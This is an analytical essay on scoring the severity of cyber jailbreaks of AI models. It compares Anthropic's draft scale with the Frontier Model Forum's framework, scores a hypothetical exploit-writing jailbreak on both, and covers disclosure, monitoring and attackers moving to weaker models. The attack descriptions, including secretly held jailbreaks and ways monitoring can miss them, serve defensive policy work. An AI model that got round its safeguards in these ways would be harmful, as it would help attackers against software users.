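If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level. Reviewers may assign a higher level, for example because the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or because no quick fix exists, but not a lower one. This makes it harder for a developer to justify lowering an inconvenient score. The developer may still be tempted to score the capability gain too low at the start, so that judgment needs an outside check more than any other.

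Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, an imaginary jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, and Anthropic rates the jailbreak above CJS-0. In a third, a present-day model does the same thing, but Anthropic rates the jailbreak CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

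A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools in the comparison. It also has the main problem of marginal risk, which is that a jailbreak can become less "severe" when a competitor releases something dangerous. Amazon's finding would score CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and would have won under it, so it can't expect others to treat the scale as neutral.

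The Frontier Model Forum published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four similar scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Raters combine severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating, so a trivial gain should keep it down even if the jailbreak is easy to use, and a large gain should keep it up even if the technique is obscure.

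The frameworks define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic's draft refers to what would help an expert. The Forum gives a 3 when the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards, and a 0 when the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools. Because these scores use different comparisons, a jailbreak of a weak model could fit both. A complete bypass might restore everything the model can do and still add nothing to what attackers have. The sensible score is then 0, since capability gain is meant to measure new danger.

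The Forum's version 1.0 is not yet a standard. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it against different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. A developer could use it now to practise on old findings, but should wait for the final version before writing it into a release target.

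### One finding, scored on both

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account gets a model to write working exploits for one family of web-server flaws. No other public model can do this, and an expert would need days to write each one. The prompts take a practised user about 20 tries. The researcher reports the jailbreak only to the developer. The scores below are one plausible reading of each framework, and another rater could easily differ by a point.

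| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, perhaps 3 out of 4, because it speeds up experts | 2 out of 3, because it beats existing tools but falls short of the unprotected model |
| Breadth or scope | Low but above 0, because it works on a type of flaw and not just one | 1 out of 3, because a 3 requires two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Low, because it takes skill and many tries | 1 out of 3, for the same reason |
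| Ease of discovery | 0, because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | 1 or 2 out of 3, because finding it took no special access or large budget |

The last row could change what the developer does. Anthropic's draft lowers the score if the technique is confidential, which makes sense for estimating how soon that technique will reach an attacker. The Forum's score depends on how hard the technique is to find, which is a better guide to whether a stranger will find it independently. A developer that relied on the score of 0 might wait a month to fix a jailbreak that someone else with an ordinary account could find the next day.

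If the researcher posted the prompts online, both discovery scores would rise to the maximum. If a downloadable model could write the same exploits six months later, both capability scores would fall to zero, even if the developer had fixed nothing. A zero means that the developer should handle the finding under its ordinary policies and existing cybersecurity ratings. The Forum stresses that such a finding can still be harmful.

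### What a severity score leaves out

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes a common scale but warns against letting it decide what to fix first. CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be in theory, and the rating doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-driven deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that includes such factors. Another system, which predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, can reportedly give the same protection as CVSS with an eighth of the repair work.

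The article's main example of missing context for jailbreaks is what the model can access. The same technique is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent with access to a company's live systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft takes a similar view and judges an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access, not by the jailbreak technique alone.

The criticism applies less to a developer running its own service than to its customers. A company with 10,000 unpatched flaws needs help choosing which to fix first, while a developer may have only a handful of serious jailbreaks and can fix each one centrally. The developer also has logs that may show whether anyone is using the jailbreaks. However, active misuse should override a low score, and neither set of four axes measures it directly.

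Resilient Cyber also argues that a body such as the security nonprofit OWASP should own the scale, because developers shouldn't control how their own failures are rated. Its author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project, so he has a stake in this too, but the point is sound. The Forum is more independent than a single company, but its members are the companies whose models outsiders are breaking.

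Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks. Their logic would not work for child sexual abuse material, where a jailbreak can cause the full harm without adding any new capability. The capability axis makes sense for biological weapons, but raters would have no reference as convenient as a list of security flaws that other models can or can't find.

### How fast the developer has to respond

If every safeguard eventually fails, the target should include how long it stays broken. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of a hypothetical developer's safeguards. The risk didn't cross the limit until three months later, because even attackers with full access to the model need time to complete a large project. The developer had promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, so its response was fast enough.

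The three months start when the safeguards fail, which may be long before the developer finds out. Suppose a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before someone reports it. If the developer fixes it four weeks later, it keeps a promise to respond within a month of a report, but 14 weeks have passed since the failure and the risk is over the limit. A target should therefore set separate time limits for noticing a failure and for fixing it, and the two together should fit within the time available.

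Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and says this has hurt it with customers. If it deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days, it could examine traffic from less than half of the ten weeks in this example. It has also promised that a team will monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it has set no deadline for finishing the work.

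The Fable 5 case gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer can respond. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order. But the technique was narrow, Anthropic had the government's full attention, and nobody could use the jailbreak in the meantime because the model was offline.

For scams, losses grow in proportion to the time taken to fix a jailbreak. In the earlier scam example, each day that a public jailbreak kept the success rate at 80% instead of 4% would cost victims about $208,000 more. If the fix took 30 days, they would lose an extra $6.2 million, which is more than they would lose in a full year with the safeguards working. A developer with a reduction target should include such periods in its yearly average.

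Some harms are done, or beyond the developer's control, before any response could help. Examples include abuse images, sabotage of medical devices, and weapons work that needs only one good plan. The same is true of a working exploit, because an attacker can keep it after the developer closes the jailbreak and may use it within hours. Even a one-day response to these harms protects only later victims, so the developer has to prevent the first success or keep the capability from the public. A fast response doesn't help with downloaded models either.

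### Reports, and attackers who don't make them

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. After the relaunch, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

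In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. Both June findings departed from this practice. Pliny published the jailbreak without going to Anthropic first, which gave attackers the same information as Anthropic. Amazon's concerns reached senior officials, and Anthropic says the government then gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The available accounts don't establish whether Amazon had told Anthropic beforehand. A shared rule could require the finder to send the full technique to the developer and a government testing body at the same time. The developer could then start on a fix while the testing body checked how serious the jailbreak was, and neither would have to rely on the other's summary.

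Anthropic hopes that it and its partners will find major jailbreaks before criminals do. Bounties help, but mainly by attracting people who would not have attacked anyone. The most Anthropic offered in its earlier bounty programme was $35,000, which is generous for a researcher but wouldn't attract a gang that expects to earn $500,000 from a working jailbreak. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive cyber work. Such criminals have a strong incentive to keep a good technique secret and use it sparingly.

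A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody has a jailbreak. Honest researchers may find a jailbreak that a criminal is keeping secret, but this can take a long time. If they have a 5% chance of finding it each month, there is about a 54% chance that they won't find it within a year. Routine retraining could stop it from working sooner, even if nobody reports it.

Monitoring can catch jailbreaks that bounties miss, because an attacker has to send requests to benefit from one. The developer should search its logs for harmful answers as well as known techniques, since a hidden jailbreak won't match those techniques. It could also ask a trusted tester to use a new jailbreak on the live service without telling the monitoring team. If the team doesn't notice within the promised time, detection is too slow, and the developer has found this out before a criminal could exploit it.

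### When the attacker moves to a weaker model

Closing a jailbreak doesn't make the attacker give up. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research group's announcement of its results, points out that someone refused by one model can try another. Of the four models FAR.AI tested, the weakest cost a tiny fraction of what the two strongest would cost to break. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the working jailbreaks used parts that a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching.

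How much a safeguard reduces the risk then depends on how much more the strong model helps an attacker than the weaker one does. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with an unprotected strong model, 1.2% with a weaker one that anyone can jailbreak, and 0.1% without AI. If blocking the strong model makes the attacker give up on AI, the chance falls by 1.9 percentage points. If the attacker moves to the weaker model, it falls by only 0.8 points, less than half as much. The strong model's developer will see the same drop in successful attacks on its model in both cases.

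Fable 5 shows how easily a blocked request can reach another model. When its new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had matched the results in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might still refuse. But if the weaker models are as capable as Anthropic says, blocking Amazon's technique hindered attackers very little and left programmers with less help for ordinary debugging.

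Suspending a model can also push its users toward other models. AI Central reports that within 24 hours of the order, the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot had released capable models that anyone can download, and Zhipu presented the ban as proof that foreign customers couldn't depend on American models. No government can withdraw the copies people download. An official weighing a recall should therefore compare the jailbroken model with whatever its users will switch to. Those users include honest people who would have used the jailbroken model to fix the same flaws.

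These arguments don't excuse a jailbreak that unlocks abilities no other model has, because the attacker couldn't get equivalent help elsewhere. But if scams fall by 90% on a developer's service, the developer should ask banks and other providers whether scams have fallen anywhere else.
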